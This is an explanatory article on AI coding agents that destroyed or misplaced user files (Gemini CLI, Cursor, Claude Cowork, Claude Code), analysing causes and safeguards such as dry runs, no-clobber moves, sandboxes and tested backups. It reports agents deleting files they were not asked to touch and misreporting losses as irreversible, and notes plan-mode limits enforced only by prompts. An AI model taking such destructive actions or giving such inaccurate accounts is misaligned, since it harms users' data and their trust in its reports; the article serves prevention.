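The session log, which contains the agent's commands and the replies it received, doesn't show mkdir failing. The only basis for that claim was a guess by the agent, which had lost track of the files and said in its apology that the command had "likely" failed. Gupta wrote in his analysis that it had "almost certainly" failed, but he warned readers that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. WinBuzzer then reported as fact that the folder was never created.

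There were good reasons to doubt this explanation. When mkdir fails, it normally prints an error. If the files had overwritten each other, the last one should also have been on the desktop under the name "anuraag_xyz project", but one participant pointed out that the agent's listings showed no such file. Another suspected that mkdir had worked but created the folder somewhere else. A third thought the files must still exist and suggested they were in the top folder of the drive.

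That guess was correct. Gupta wrote in his bug report on GitHub that he had found the files there after a deeper search, and apologized for raising the alarm. He blamed the agent's replies and the later analysis by Gemini and Claude for sending him "down a bad rabbit hole". He still considered the behavior a bug, though a much less severe one. The last comment in the frontpage copy quotes his correction and links to it.

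He didn't explain how the files got there, but a problem with quotation marks could explain it. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a platform for JavaScript programs. When Node.js passes a command to another Windows program, it normally puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the command, and cmd.exe treats that backslash as part of the path. The destination `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` would become `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`. A path that starts with a backslash begins at the top of the drive, and since there is nothing above the top, the two dots have no effect. So mkdir would have created `C:\anuraag_xyz project` and reported success, and the move command, with the same quotation marks, would have put the files there.

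This is an inference from where the files turned up, but similar accidents do happen on Windows. A reply in a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, explains that certain quoting between PowerShell and cmd.exe can reduce a path to the root of the drive. The command in that case was a deletion.

Many accounts of the Gemini case still lack the correction. Benj Edwards's Ars Technica article, *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes* (2025), presents it as a loss in its title. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* attributes to Gupta the claim that the moves overwrote all but one file, and links to the GitHub report where he later withdrew that claim. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Google Gemini CLI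 AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), counts the case as an incident because of the "irreversible data loss". Estimates of how often agents destroy files will probably include some losses that did not happen if they rely on such databases.

### Checking the result of each step

The agent sent files to a folder it had never seen, which was an error whether the folder was missing or in the wrong place. WinBuzzer, following Gupta's analysis, says the agent lacked a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the disk after each change to see whether it took effect. This is the only part of the analysis that holds up.

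The agent checked only the old folder, which would be empty after a successful move, a series of overwrites or a move to the wrong place. Only checking the destination could reveal which of these had happened. Checking for error codes might not have helped either, because if mkdir created the folder at the top of the drive, Windows would have reported success.

For Gupta's request, a safe sequence would have been short:

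1. List everything in the old folder, including hidden files, and save the list. Confirm that nothing on the desktop already has the new folder's name.
2. Create the new folder and list the desktop. If the folder isn't there, stop.
3. Move one file, with a backslash at the end of the destination. Confirm that it has left the old folder and arrived in the new one at the same size.
4. Move everything else, including the subfolders, and compare the new folder with the saved list.
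5. Leave the old folder before renaming it, or ask the user to rename it.

Gupta's agent would have stopped at the second step, with every file still in its original place.

In that step the agent should list the desktop's contents rather than look up the new folder by name. If quotation marks caused the problem, they could have distorted the path in the check too. A command such as `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` would then have listed the folder at the top of the drive, and the agent would have taken this as confirmation. The command `dir ..` has no quotation marks and would have shown what was actually on the desktop.

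The agent also has to stop when a result is not what it expected. In this case, the subfolders that remained after `move *` were a small warning. The agent had apparently expected the command to move everything, but it worked around the mismatch and continued. One participant in the thread had noticed the same habit in Claude, which tends to announce "Let's try a different approach" when it should tell the user that something is blocking the task. The harness could make stopping more likely by requiring the agent to write down the expected result before each command, and by pausing the session if a listing doesn't match.

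A sandbox would have helped, although another participant argued that, since the files disappeared from inside the project folder, it would not. The files went outside that folder, so a sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have blocked the first command. The agent could not have done the task as planned, but the user would have learned of the problem before any files moved.

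### Vanlightly's case for planned repair

Checks reduce failures but don't prevent all of them. In *Remediation*, Jack Vanlightly uses the Gemini case to argue that developers should plan how to repair an agent's damage as carefully as they try to prevent it. He calls the agent's problem model drift, meaning that its picture of the files no longer matched the disk. Such an agent is poorly equipped to repair the damage because it plans the repair from the same false picture. Vanlightly writes that after reading the transcript, he wouldn't want such an agent to attempt a repair, in case it did more damage.

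Vanlightly therefore wants developers to ask, before they release an agent, what damage its tools and permissions allow, whether each harmful action can be undone, and who or what should undo it. A person or a separate system may have to make the repair. The old data must also still exist, because reversing the agent's steps can't restore it otherwise. He borrows several methods from databases and file systems, including read-only backups, journals that record every operation before it takes effect, and versioned storage that keeps earlier contents.

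Vanlightly believed that the moves had deleted the files one by one. He was wrong about that, but his argument still holds, and what actually happened supports part of it. The agent called the loss irreversible when a person could reverse it by moving the files back. Replit's agent had made a similar mistake days earlier, when it told a user that a deleted database could not be restored. An agent's claim that data is gone is therefore a poor reason to stop looking. Gupta found the files by searching more of the drive.

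The case also shows that a journal is useful only if it records each file's full path after the move, as reported by the file system. If it had just copied the agent's commands, it would have listed "..\anuraag_xyz project" as the destination, and Gupta would have gone back to the desktop and found nothing.

### What Google has changed

Google did not respond to Mashable's request for comment, according to Slashdot. The OECD entry says that Google issued urgent patches. But its text is marked as AI-generated and also covers a separate problem with unauthorized code execution, so it doesn't establish that Google fixed the problem with file moves.

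A later change probably makes this failure less likely. Gemini CLI's current documentation, *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, states that Windows commands now run in PowerShell instead of cmd.exe. PowerShell correctly parses the backslash that Node.js puts before a quotation mark, so the path should arrive intact. In PowerShell, "move" runs the command Move-Item, which can still rename a file when the destination folder is missing, but normally gives an error instead of replacing an existing file. It is unclear whether Google switched because of Gupta's report.

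Gemini CLI also offers checkpoints, which users have to turn on and can return to with the command /restore. Its documentation lists the built-in tools for writing and replacing text as the triggers, so shell commands like those in Gupta's session would not create one. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists fixes for file operations, state recovery and Windows terminal behavior in version 0.64.0, released on October 14, 2026, but the summary is too brief to tell whether they affect moves.

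Someone in Gupta's position today would probably use a different program. In *An important update*, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans on June 18, 2026. Google directed those users to a new agent, Antigravity CLI, and kept Gemini CLI available to business customers and developers with paid API keys.

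## Cursor, 2026: 883 images renamed to a single name

In 2026, a Cursor user lost files to the kind of overwriting that Gupta had wrongly suspected. The user asked the agent to rename about 883 JPEG images whose names began with "ToBeNamed_", in a Mac folder of more than 1,100 files. According to the user's bug report, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, each new name should have kept the image's bag number and its place in the sequence. The agent instead wrote a loop that gave every image the same name, so each one overwrote the one before until only one image, of about 50 KB, was left. The agent left the other 250 or so files alone, as instructed.

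The user was running Cursor 3.4.20, which was built on May 15, 2026, according to the version details in another forum thread, *Bug Report*. Cursor had reached version 3.9.16 by June 27, so the loss probably happened in the second half of May or in June.

The user blamed the agent's use of a bash feature in zsh, a different command-line program. The post doesn't include the script, and Cursor's staff noted the session's ID but published no findings. The explanation is still much better supported than the one in the Gemini case, because zsh's documentation describes the behavior and anyone can reproduce it with three files.

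### How an empty value gave every file the same name

Bash and zsh are shells, programs that interpret commands entered at the command line. Their languages are so similar that many scripts run in both. Macs have used zsh by default since 2019, but many shell scripts online are written for bash, which may be why the agent wrote a bash script.

A script for this task has to pick the number out of each old name and put it into the new one. The agent's loop probably looked something like this, with "Bag12" as an invented label:

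```
for f in ToBeNamed_*.jpg; do
  if [[ $f =~ _([0-9]+)\.jpg$ ]]; then
    mv "$f" "Bag12_${BASH_REMATCH[1]}.jpg"
  fi
done
```

The second line compares the file name with a pattern, in which round brackets mark the part to capture, here the digits. Bash stores the captured text in a variable called BASH_REMATCH. Zsh accepts the same comparison but stores the result in the variables MATCH and match, unless the user has switched on an option that is also called BASH_REMATCH. Peter Stephenson, a zsh developer, explained this on the project's mailing list in 2008, and zsh's current documentation has the same rule.

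In zsh, then, the comparison succeeds and the loop goes on to the move. But nothing has been stored in BASH_REMATCH, and by default a shell treats a missing variable as empty text. The number disappears from the new name:

| Source | Name in bash | Name in zsh | Images left in zsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToBeNamed_0001.jpg | Bag12_0001.jpg | Bag12_.jpg | 3 |
| ToBeNamed_0002.jpg | Bag12_0002.jpg | Bag12_.jpg | 2 |
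| ToBeNamed_0003.jpg | Bag12_0003.jpg | Bag12_.jpg | 1 |

With 883 files, 882 images are gone at the end, and the survivor is whichever came last.

Running the script explicitly in bash or using the zsh variable would have avoided this. Putting `set -u` at the top of the script would have made the shell stop with an error at the missing variable, before it moved anything. However, `set -u` does not catch a variable with the wrong value.

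A similar loss happened with Substage, a Mac program that turns plain English requests into shell commands. In *Rename collection of selected files...deleted all but one!*, a user describes asking it to change the extension of selected images from .jpg to .jpeg. Substage suggested a loop that went through the files but built each new name from a second variable that never changed, so every image got the same new name and only one remained in the folder. The user had read and confirmed the command, and even afterward thought it looked as if it should have worked. This user was luckier, because all 779 images were in the Trash.

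### The condition for a safe rename

A bulk rename gives each file in a batch a new path. It is safe only if every file gets a different path and none of the new paths is already taken by a file outside the batch.

The first half is easy to test by counting. Suppose the agent has saved its plan as a text file, with one source and its destination on each line, separated by a tab:

```
wc -l < plan.tsv                        883
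cut -f 2 plan.tsv | sort -fu | wc -l      1
```

The first command counts the sources and the second counts the distinct destinations. If the numbers differ, the rename will destroy at least the difference, which here is 882 files. The "f" in `sort -fu` makes the count ignore case. A Mac's file system normally does the same, so Bag12_a.jpg and bag12_A.jpg would be the same path.

Besides comparing the counts, the agent has to check whether a file already exists at each destination. If one of the 250 other files had already been called Bag12_0002.jpg, a correct script would have overwritten it even though all 883 destinations were different.

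The order of renames matters when a file's new name already belongs to another file in the batch. Suppose the owner of three images numbered 0001 to 0003 wants to make room for a new first image, so each number has to go up by one. The new names are all different, and no file outside the batch has any of them. But if the agent starts by renaming 0001 to 0002, it replaces image 2. The next rename moves image 1 from 0002 to 0003 and replaces image 3, and the last moves image 1 to 0004. Only one image is left, as in the Cursor case. Starting with 0003 and working down keeps all three. If two files have to swap names, no order works, so one of them needs a temporary name first.

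A stricter rule, that no destination may exist when the rename begins, is easier to apply. If the destinations also differ from one another, the agent can safely rename the files in any order. Even when renumbering files, the agent can meet this rule by moving them into a new, empty folder under their new names.

### What a dry run has to show

A dry run for a rename needs to list the full source and destination paths for each file, after the shell has expanded all the variables. The script shows only `${BASH_REMATCH[1]}`, which looks right to anyone who doesn't know how zsh differs from bash. The list would have shown Bag12_.jpg as the destination on every line.

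Cursor's staff advised the user to put `echo` in front of the `mv` command, so that the loop prints each move instead of carrying it out, and then to check that the destinations are unique. This takes a few seconds. The output omits the quotation marks, so when names contain spaces it is hard to see where the source ends and the destination begins. Printing a tab or an arrow between the two solves that.

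The dry run also has to use the same shell as the real command. If the agent had tested its loop in bash, the list would have had 883 correct names, and the same loop in zsh would still have destroyed the images. The best protection is to save the list, check it, and have the real run read its moves from that file instead of recomputing them. Swapping the list's two columns also gives the moves that undo the rename, though they can't bring back a file that another one has replaced.

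A person would have caught this error on the first screen of the list. But a person might miss two matching names 600 lines apart, so a program should look for those. A person is better at noticing that the numbers belong to the wrong bag, or that the list includes files that should have been left alone. Stating how many files the rename will skip, here about 250, makes wrongly included files easier to spot.

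Some programs do a dry run by default. Willison (2025) describes F2, a renaming tool by Ayooluwa Isaiah, which prints a table of each file's original name, new name and status. It renames nothing until the user runs it again with the option `-x`. An agent using such a tool would have to skip the dry run deliberately.

Even a correct list describes the folder only at the moment the program made it. A second later, a sync program may add a file at one of the destinations, or a camera import may add more files that match the pattern. Checking each destination just before its move makes an overwrite less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Wooledge wiki, a reference on shell scripting, has rename loops that skip existing destinations, and it warns that another program can still create a file between the check and the move. A dry run also can't predict that a disk will fill up or disconnect halfway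 through, so the agent has to compare the folder with the list afterward.

### Moves that refuse to overwrite

Closing the remaining gap requires a move command that will not replace an existing file. The ordinary `mv` usually replaces one without asking for confirmation. Under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, which Arch Linux reproduces in its manual pages, `mv` prompts before replacing a file if the script includes the `-i` option. Without that option, it prompts only in unusual cases, such as when the destination is write-protected.

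The option `-n`, for "no clobber", makes `mv` skip any move whose destination exists. This table shows what the loop would have left behind with different options, assuming the same empty variable:

| Command | Images left | Built into macOS |
|---|---|---|
| `mv` | 1 | yes |
| `mv -n` | 883, of which 882 keep their old names | yes |
| `mv -b` | 2 | no |
| `mv --backup=numbered` | 883, of which 882 are numbered backups | no |

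The last two options come from GNU's version of the command, which is standard on Linux. According to GNU's *mv* manual, `-b` saves the file about to be replaced under its old name plus a suffix. By default the suffix is the same each time, so each saved copy replaces the one before it, and only the last two images survive. With numbered backups, every image survives, though the owner would have to work out which is which.

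The `-n` option would therefore have saved every image. But Apple's *MV(1)* (2013), the manual page included with macOS, calls `-n` non-standard and doesn't recommend it in scripts, presumably because a script may later run on a system where the option is missing or works differently. For a one-time rename on a known machine, that risk matters much less than losing the files.

Systems differ in what they report after skipping a file. In *Use the -n/-i flags to avoid overwriting files with cp and mv*, alexwlchan tested the copy command `cp -n` on an existing file on macOS. The file kept its old contents and the command returned 1, which signals failure. In a GNU bug discussion (2023), a contributor argued for reporting failure, as FreeBSD does, because POSIX defines success as having copied all the files. GNU adopted that for `cp -n` and `mv -n`, but a later patch by Pádraig Brady made them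 report success again. GNU's current version has a separate option, `--update=none-fail`, for scripts that need an error.

An agent that relies on the exit status may report 883 successful renames after making only one. It is safer to check after each move that the source file is gone, and to stop if it isn't. In the Cursor case, this check would have ended the loop at the second file.

`mv -n` can still overwrite a file if it checks the destination and renames in separate steps, because another program can create a file in between. GNU fixed this in 2018, in version 8.30 of its tools, according to a release note quoted by Matthew Miller. The fix needs support from the operating system, which recent Linux and macOS kernels provide. The note covers only GNU's program, so it doesn't show that Apple's `mv` is equally safe. On Windows, the rename command `ren` fails by default if the new name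 is already taken.

### Cursor's advice

The user had already tried Time Machine, Apple's backup program, and found no local snapshots. Cursor's staff suggested checking for older versions in any cloud service that had synced the folder, and for the originals on the camera, phone or memory card. They also named recovery programs such as PhotoRec, advised the user to stop writing to the disk, and put the chances of recovery at "medium". That estimate may be optimistic for a recent Mac, because macOS reports free blocks to the solid-state drive, which may then erase them.

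The staff advised users to make a copy before any large batch operation, either with `cp -R folder folder.bak` or by committing the folder to Git. If the other images were about the same size as the one that remained, a copy of all 883 would have taken up about 44 megabytes. It would not have been a true backup, because the agent could reach it, but it would probably have survived this loop, which touched only one set of files in one folder.

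They also told users not to let bulk moves run without approval. This is reasonable, but the Substage user read a faulty loop and still approved it. Approval is more useful if the user sees the list of moves instead of the script. A sandbox wouldn't have stopped the loop either. Under Cursor's *Run Modes*, a command goes to an automatic reviewer only if it needs access beyond the sandbox, and renaming files inside the project folder doesn't need that access.

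The staff's last suggestion was to use Plan mode for unfamiliar tasks. Cursor's *Plan Mode* explains that in this mode the agent does research and writes a plan for the user to review before it builds anything. But the staff cautioned that, at the time, only the system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model) restricted shell commands in Plan mode. The harness did not block them, so a model that did not follow its instructions could still have run the rename.

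Such instructions can fail. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, a user of a February 2026 version reports that the agent changed code when asked to revise the plan. Another user wrote in *Better access management when agent in different mode* that the agent could be persuaded to write files. A staff member replied that Plan mode should now edit only plain-text Markdown files, but didn't mention shell commands.

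Cursor has since restricted Ask mode, a different mode meant for answering questions without changing anything. In *Ask Mode Terminal Commands*, a user describes an agent that staged a file in Ask mode and then tried to commit and push it to a remote server. Staff conceded that the write protection depended on a sandbox that wasn't always active. By July 2026, according to staff replies in *Ask mode*, Cursor was rolling out a read-only sandbox for the mode's shell. It turned the shell off on systems without a suitable sandbox, and some users complained that they had lost harmless commands too.

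Cursor does not appear to have announced the same block for Plan mode. Google took a stricter approach with Gemini CLI. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a harness that gives the agent only a subset of its tools while it plans and prevents it from modifying the user's files. Cursor users planning a bulk rename can get closer to this by requiring approval for every command, as staff recommended for Ask mode before the block.

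## Claude, February and November 2026: deleted photos and lecture notes, and how they were recovered

The Cursor user looked for a Time Machine snapshot of the lost images and found none. Two people whose files Claude deleted in 2026 recovered them because a cloud service had kept the deleted files for a limited time. In October 2026, a Swedish production company whose backup had failed lost the finished edit of a television season. It is disputed whether an AI agent deleted the edit.

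### A desktop cleanup that deleted 15 years of photos

In early February 2026, Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organize his wife's desktop. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder with all the photos his wife had taken on her camera in 15 years. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at more than 15,000, and The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* quotes Davidov's account at length.

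Davidov wrote that the agent had been trying to rename something when it deleted the photos. Some reports, including the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, make it sound as if the agent deleted the photos instead of the Office files. In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, Claude wrote that it made the mistake while reorganizing the photos. Its script ran `rm -rf` on the existing "photos" folder, which Claude had mistaken for "a separate empty folder". This step was probably separate from the one Davidov had approved. It is unclear whether the agent asked for approval again, and users who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

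Nobody has published the script or the folder paths, so it is unknown whether a clash of names caused the loss. A difference in capital letters is one possibility. In the example on Anthropic's *Organize files by what's in them*, Cowork sorts a cluttered desktop into five folders, one of them called Photos. By default, a Mac treats "Photos" and "photos" as the same name. A script that tried to replace the old folder with a new one could then have gone wrong like this:

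```
mkdir -p Photos        reports success, because photos exists
mv photos/* Photos/    changes nothing: the files are already there
rm -rf photos          deletes every photo
```

On most Linux systems, the same three commands would move the photos to a new folder and delete the empty old one. On a Mac there was only one folder, which the agent would have mistaken for two. This explanation would fit both Davidov's remark about renaming and Claude's message, but so would other errors, such as a script that checked for files in the wrong place and found none.

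Whatever the cause, `rmdir` would not have removed the photos folder, because it only removes empty folders. Programmers may avoid it on Macs because the Finder often leaves a hidden file called .DS_Store in folders that look empty, which makes `rmdir` fail. The script could delete that file by name and run `rmdir` again.

### Why the deletion spread to iCloud

Davidov first checked the Trash, but the photos were not there because the agent had deleted them with a shell command. Another user reports in *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* that a project and everything else in its parent folder disappeared, and none of it was in the Trash. Davidov's wife had never set up Time Machine, and data recovery programs found nothing.

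The photos were not in her iCloud folder either, because iCloud had already synced the new arrangement of the desktop. A sync service keeps a folder the same on every device, so it has to pass on deletions as well as new files. Otherwise, files deleted on a laptop would come back from the server.

To tell a deleted file from a new one, a sync program typically keeps a record of what the folder contained at the last sync. Suppose a photo is on the server but not on the Mac:

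| At the last sync | On the Mac now | On the server now | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | missing | present | deletes the photo from the server |
| absent | missing | present | downloads the photo to the Mac |

The Mac and the server look the same in both rows. In the first, the program determines from its record that someone has deleted the photo on the Mac, but it cannot determine whether the deletion was a mistake. An overwritten file spreads the same way, because the program detects a newer version and sends it to the other devices.

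Closing the sync program before the agent starts does not reliably stop deletions from spreading to other computers. The programmer in *Careful with Dropbox* had closed Dropbox first, and the deletions still spread. Dropbox had moved its folder to a location meant for Apple's File Provider, the part of macOS that handles cloud folders, and the programmer could not switch back. The Mac apparently tracked the deletions there while Dropbox was closed.

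### How iCloud's 30-day retention saved the photos

Davidov called Apple, whose support staff told him about a way to restore files no longer in iCloud Drive. Apple keeps these files for 30 days, according to his post, so the photos were still on its servers. Davidov wrote that he was watching tens of thousands of files load.

The user has to notice the loss before the 30-day recovery period ends. If the agent deleted the photos on February 7, the date in the incident database, they would have been recoverable until about March 9. In a later post quoted by Mint, Davidov was relieved that Claude had admitted the mistake at once, because he might otherwise have let the recovery option expire. That period would be less useful to someone whose agent deleted the wrong photos as duplicates and reported a successful cleanup.

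Davidov advised people not to let Cowork into their real file system or near anything hard to repair. That advice is difficult to follow when the task is to tidy a real desktop. It would be more practical to move the photos folder out of the agent's reach before it starts, and to let the agent move files but not delete them.

### A page-number check that deleted a syllabus

William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, he found a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for fall 2026 and a set of class notes from 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* reports that he posted about it on November 6, 2026.

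NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes more of the message. By Claude's account, it had deleted a year of notes during a check that found one wrong reference, to page 485 instead of 484, and it had not yet edited the notes to correct it.

The cause is unknown. Baude later said that he had not asked Claude to reorganize any files, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. He didn't say which model he was using. Claude described the deleted notes as "top-level", which suggests that they were directly in a main folder rather than in a subfolder. Claude may have been trying to delete temporary copies it had made there, but this is a guess.

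Limiting Claude's permissions would have prevented the loss. Claude needed only read access to find wrong page numbers in the notes, and Baude could have made the corrections from a list. If he wanted Claude to make them, he could have put a copy of the notes in a separate folder and given Claude access only to that folder, so that it could not have accessed the syllabus.

Baude recovered everything through Dropbox. NDTV credits Dropbox's version history, which keeps earlier versions of changed or deleted files. Dropbox has generally kept these versions for 30 days on personal plans and for 180 days or more on business plans. These periods may have changed, so users may want to check their plan before relying on it.

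Claude had asked whether Baude could restore the files from Dropbox himself or whether it should retry "from the browser pane". The word "retry" suggests that it had already tried once. Claude was right to ask, given Vanlightly's warning about agents that try to repair their own damage. But if Claude could open Baude's Dropbox account in a browser, it could probably also have permanently deleted the retained files. Version history protects much better against a mistaken shell command than against an agent logged in to the account.

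### Comparing the means of recovery

The table shows what a user can expect from each place where a lost file might still exist. The periods are common defaults, and users can change some of them.

| Means of recovery | Errors it survives | For how long | Can the agent destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash | Deletions through the Finder or File Explorer, but not `rm` or overwriting | Until someone empties it | Yes, like any other folder |
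| Synced folder without version history | Loss or failure of one device, but not deletion or overwriting | Until the next sync, often seconds | Yes, from any synced device |
| Version history in a cloud service | Deletion and, if the service keeps old versions, overwriting | 30 days for deleted files in iCloud Drive; 30 days or more in Dropbox | Yes, if it can use the account |
| Local snapshot | Deletion and overwriting after the snapshot, but not failure of the disk | About a day for Time Machine's local snapshots; on ZFS, until someone deletes them | Yes, if it has administrator rights |
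| Separate backup | Deletion, overwriting and failure of the disk | As long as the owner keeps old versions | No, if it is disconnected or the agent cannot write to it |

The table leaves out Git history, which disappeared along with the files when Claude Code deleted 48,218 of them in September 2026.

Version history and snapshots can restore only what they have recorded. If Baude had written a new page of notes and Claude had deleted it before Dropbox uploaded it, Dropbox would have had nothing to restore. A nightly backup can miss up to a day's work, so it makes sense to start a backup, and wait for it to finish, just before giving an agent a large job.

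A disk that stays connected isn't a real backup if the agent can write to it, because one `rm -rf` on the wrong path could delete both the original and the copy. The owner can disconnect the disk between backups, or use a backup service that doesn't let the computer delete old versions.

Some programs sold as backup tools also work like a sync service. Every night they make the backup disk match the computer, so they delete from the disk any file that is no longer on the computer. Davidov's photos would have survived on such a disk only until the next run. To protect against a deletion that nobody notices at first, the program has to keep copies from several dates.

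How far back the copies reach depends on their spacing as well as their number. Someone who keeps the last 23 nightly copies can go back 23 days. With 7 daily, 4 weekly and 12 monthly copies, also 23 in total, they can go back about a year. But a file created and deleted between two monthly copies is lost once the daily and weekly copies containing it expire. This matters little for a photo library, where most files are old and rarely change. Time Machine uses a similar schedule, keeping hourly backups for a day, daily ones for a month and weekly ones until the disk is full.

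### The Challenge: a disputed cause and a failed backup

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, had disappeared about a month before its premiere. Its sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished material, and that the agent had deleted the whole project, according to a summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). Hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from November 22 to 2027.

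TV4's account changed over time, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. A press officer first described a technical failure, and TV4 said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting independently. She added that most production companies now use AI and that the main problem was the failed backup at Mastiff, the production company. At about 3 p.m., TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

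Digital Trends reported that Lindqvist had not entirely ruled out AI. That fits her earlier statement, which denied only that an agent had acted independently and left open whether someone had been using an AI tool. The later finding ruled out both. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports TV4's position that the cause was human error and no AI was involved.

Neither side has published evidence. Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. TV4's denial is on the record, but the company apparently completed its investigation within hours of the first report and had a reason to end an embarrassing story quickly. The cause is therefore unsettled, and the case should not count as a confirmed loss caused by an agent. Tom's Hardware still included it, with the word "reportedly", in a list of agent mishaps in its article about Baude.

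The failure of the backup is better established, since Lindqvist identified it herself. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the season again. But editing programs normally store the editors' decisions separately, in project files that list the clips to use, their order and the length of each. These files are usually tiny compared with the footage, so a separate copy every evening would have taken little time or storage.

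Mastiff has not explained how the backup failed. One common mistake is to rely on RAID, which stores data across several drives so that it survives if one breaks. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* points out that this does not protect against accidental deletion. The drives work as a single disk, so a deleted file disappears from all of them at once.

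### Testing a backup by restoring from it

A backup can fail for months without anyone noticing, because people normally need it only after a loss. The program may have stopped running when the disk filled up. It may also have missed a folder that someone added later, yet still report success every night because it copied everything on its list. An encrypted backup is useless if the only copy of the password was on the lost computer. Most of these problems would not show up in the program's status message.

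The only convincing test of a backup is to restore some files and use them. The owner should restore them to a new, empty folder so that a damaged copy can't overwrite a good original. The owner can then compare their hashes with those of the originals, leaving out files that have changed since the backup. The test should include recent files as well as old ones, because a backup that stopped in March will still restore everything from February.

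A small sample can miss a serious problem. If a fraction p of the files in a large collection is missing or damaged, the probability that a random sample of n files contains none of the bad ones is about (1 − p)^n. Suppose 1% of Davidov's 15,000 photos, or 150 photos, were missing from a backup. A random sample of 20 photos would include none of them about 82% of the time, since 0.99^20 is about 0.82. A sample of 300 would include none about 5% of the time. For a collection of this size, a program can just as easily restore and compare every file, which would reveal even a single missing photo.

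The project file for a television edit can match its original hash and still be useless if it refers to footage on a server that no longer exists. To test the recovery, someone has to open the restored project on a different computer, with the original server disconnected, and play it.

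## Claude Code, September 2026: 48,218 files deleted through linked folders

In late September 2026, a Windows developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent was clearing out an old test copy of the project. Many folders in that copy were links to the real ones, so the agent's cleanup script deleted real files along with the copies.

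The evidence comes from one person, whose original post has been deleted. News sites reported its contents in some detail, but Antipov (2026) noted in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss.

### The cleanup

The developer had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software for analyzing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, test the repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly, and the last required the agent to rebuild a test environment called the mirror.

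According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the project had a script for this, build_mirror.py, but it could not refresh an existing mirror in place. So the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. That mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to other folders. The junctions led to the live project, presumably so that the mirror did not need its own copy of everything.

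The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the other 48,218 were live files. It deleted about 540 files a second, so the developer had little chance of stopping it by watching. After the script finished, the agent wrote: "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

The mirror was unsafe even before the cleanup, because editing a file beneath one of the junctions would have changed the live file. The developer had clearly told the agent to leave the originals alone, but a path that began with the mirror's name could still lead to an original.

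### Two accounts of the script's mistake

TechRadar's two articles explain the error differently. According to the first, the agent did not recognize that the junctions were only pointers and followed them into the live files. According to the second, the script had a safeguard for linked folders, but it protected only the top level of each junction, not the folders nested below it.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script was in Python and was meant to avoid symbolic links, but that a junction is not a symbolic link. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, the script used os.walk, a Python function that visits a folder and everything beneath it, with the setting `followlinks=False`. This setting is meant to keep os.walk out of linked folders, but it relies on a test called islink, which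 returns false for a junction. The script also had its own check, which worked only at the top of a junction.

The script isn't public, but a check with that flaw could look like this:

```
for folder, subfolders, files in os.walk(mirror, followlinks=False):
    if is_junction(folder):
        continue
    for name in files:
        os.remove(os.path.join(folder, name))
```

When the script reaches a junction, `continue` skips the files directly inside it, but `os.walk` still enters the subfolders. Those subfolders aren't junctions themselves, so the check doesn't stop the script from deleting their files.

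Clearing the list of subfolders before `continue` would fix this version, but it would not help in a script that works from the bottom up, because os.walk then reaches the nested folders before the junction above them. Many deletion scripts work in that order because a folder has to be empty before they can remove it.

The agent didn't need to write this code. Python's standard function for deleting a folder tree, shutil.rmtree, has removed junctions without deleting their contents since version 3.8, released in 2019.

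### Tracing the deletion

Suppose the mirror contains one ordinary file and one junction, and the live folder contains two files:

```
C:\work\mirror\
    notes.txt
    data\              junction to C:\work\live\data
C:\work\live\
    data\
        prices.csv
        2024\
            options.csv
```

A recursive deletion script lists a folder, deletes the files in it, does the same in each subfolder and then removes the empty folder. If the script follows links, it deletes notes.txt and then enters the data junction as if it were an ordinary subfolder. When it deletes `C:\work\mirror\data\prices.csv`, Windows follows the junction and removes the file from `C:\work\live\data`. The script then enters the 2024 folder and deletes options.csv in the same way. At the end, the mirror is gone and the live data folder is empty.

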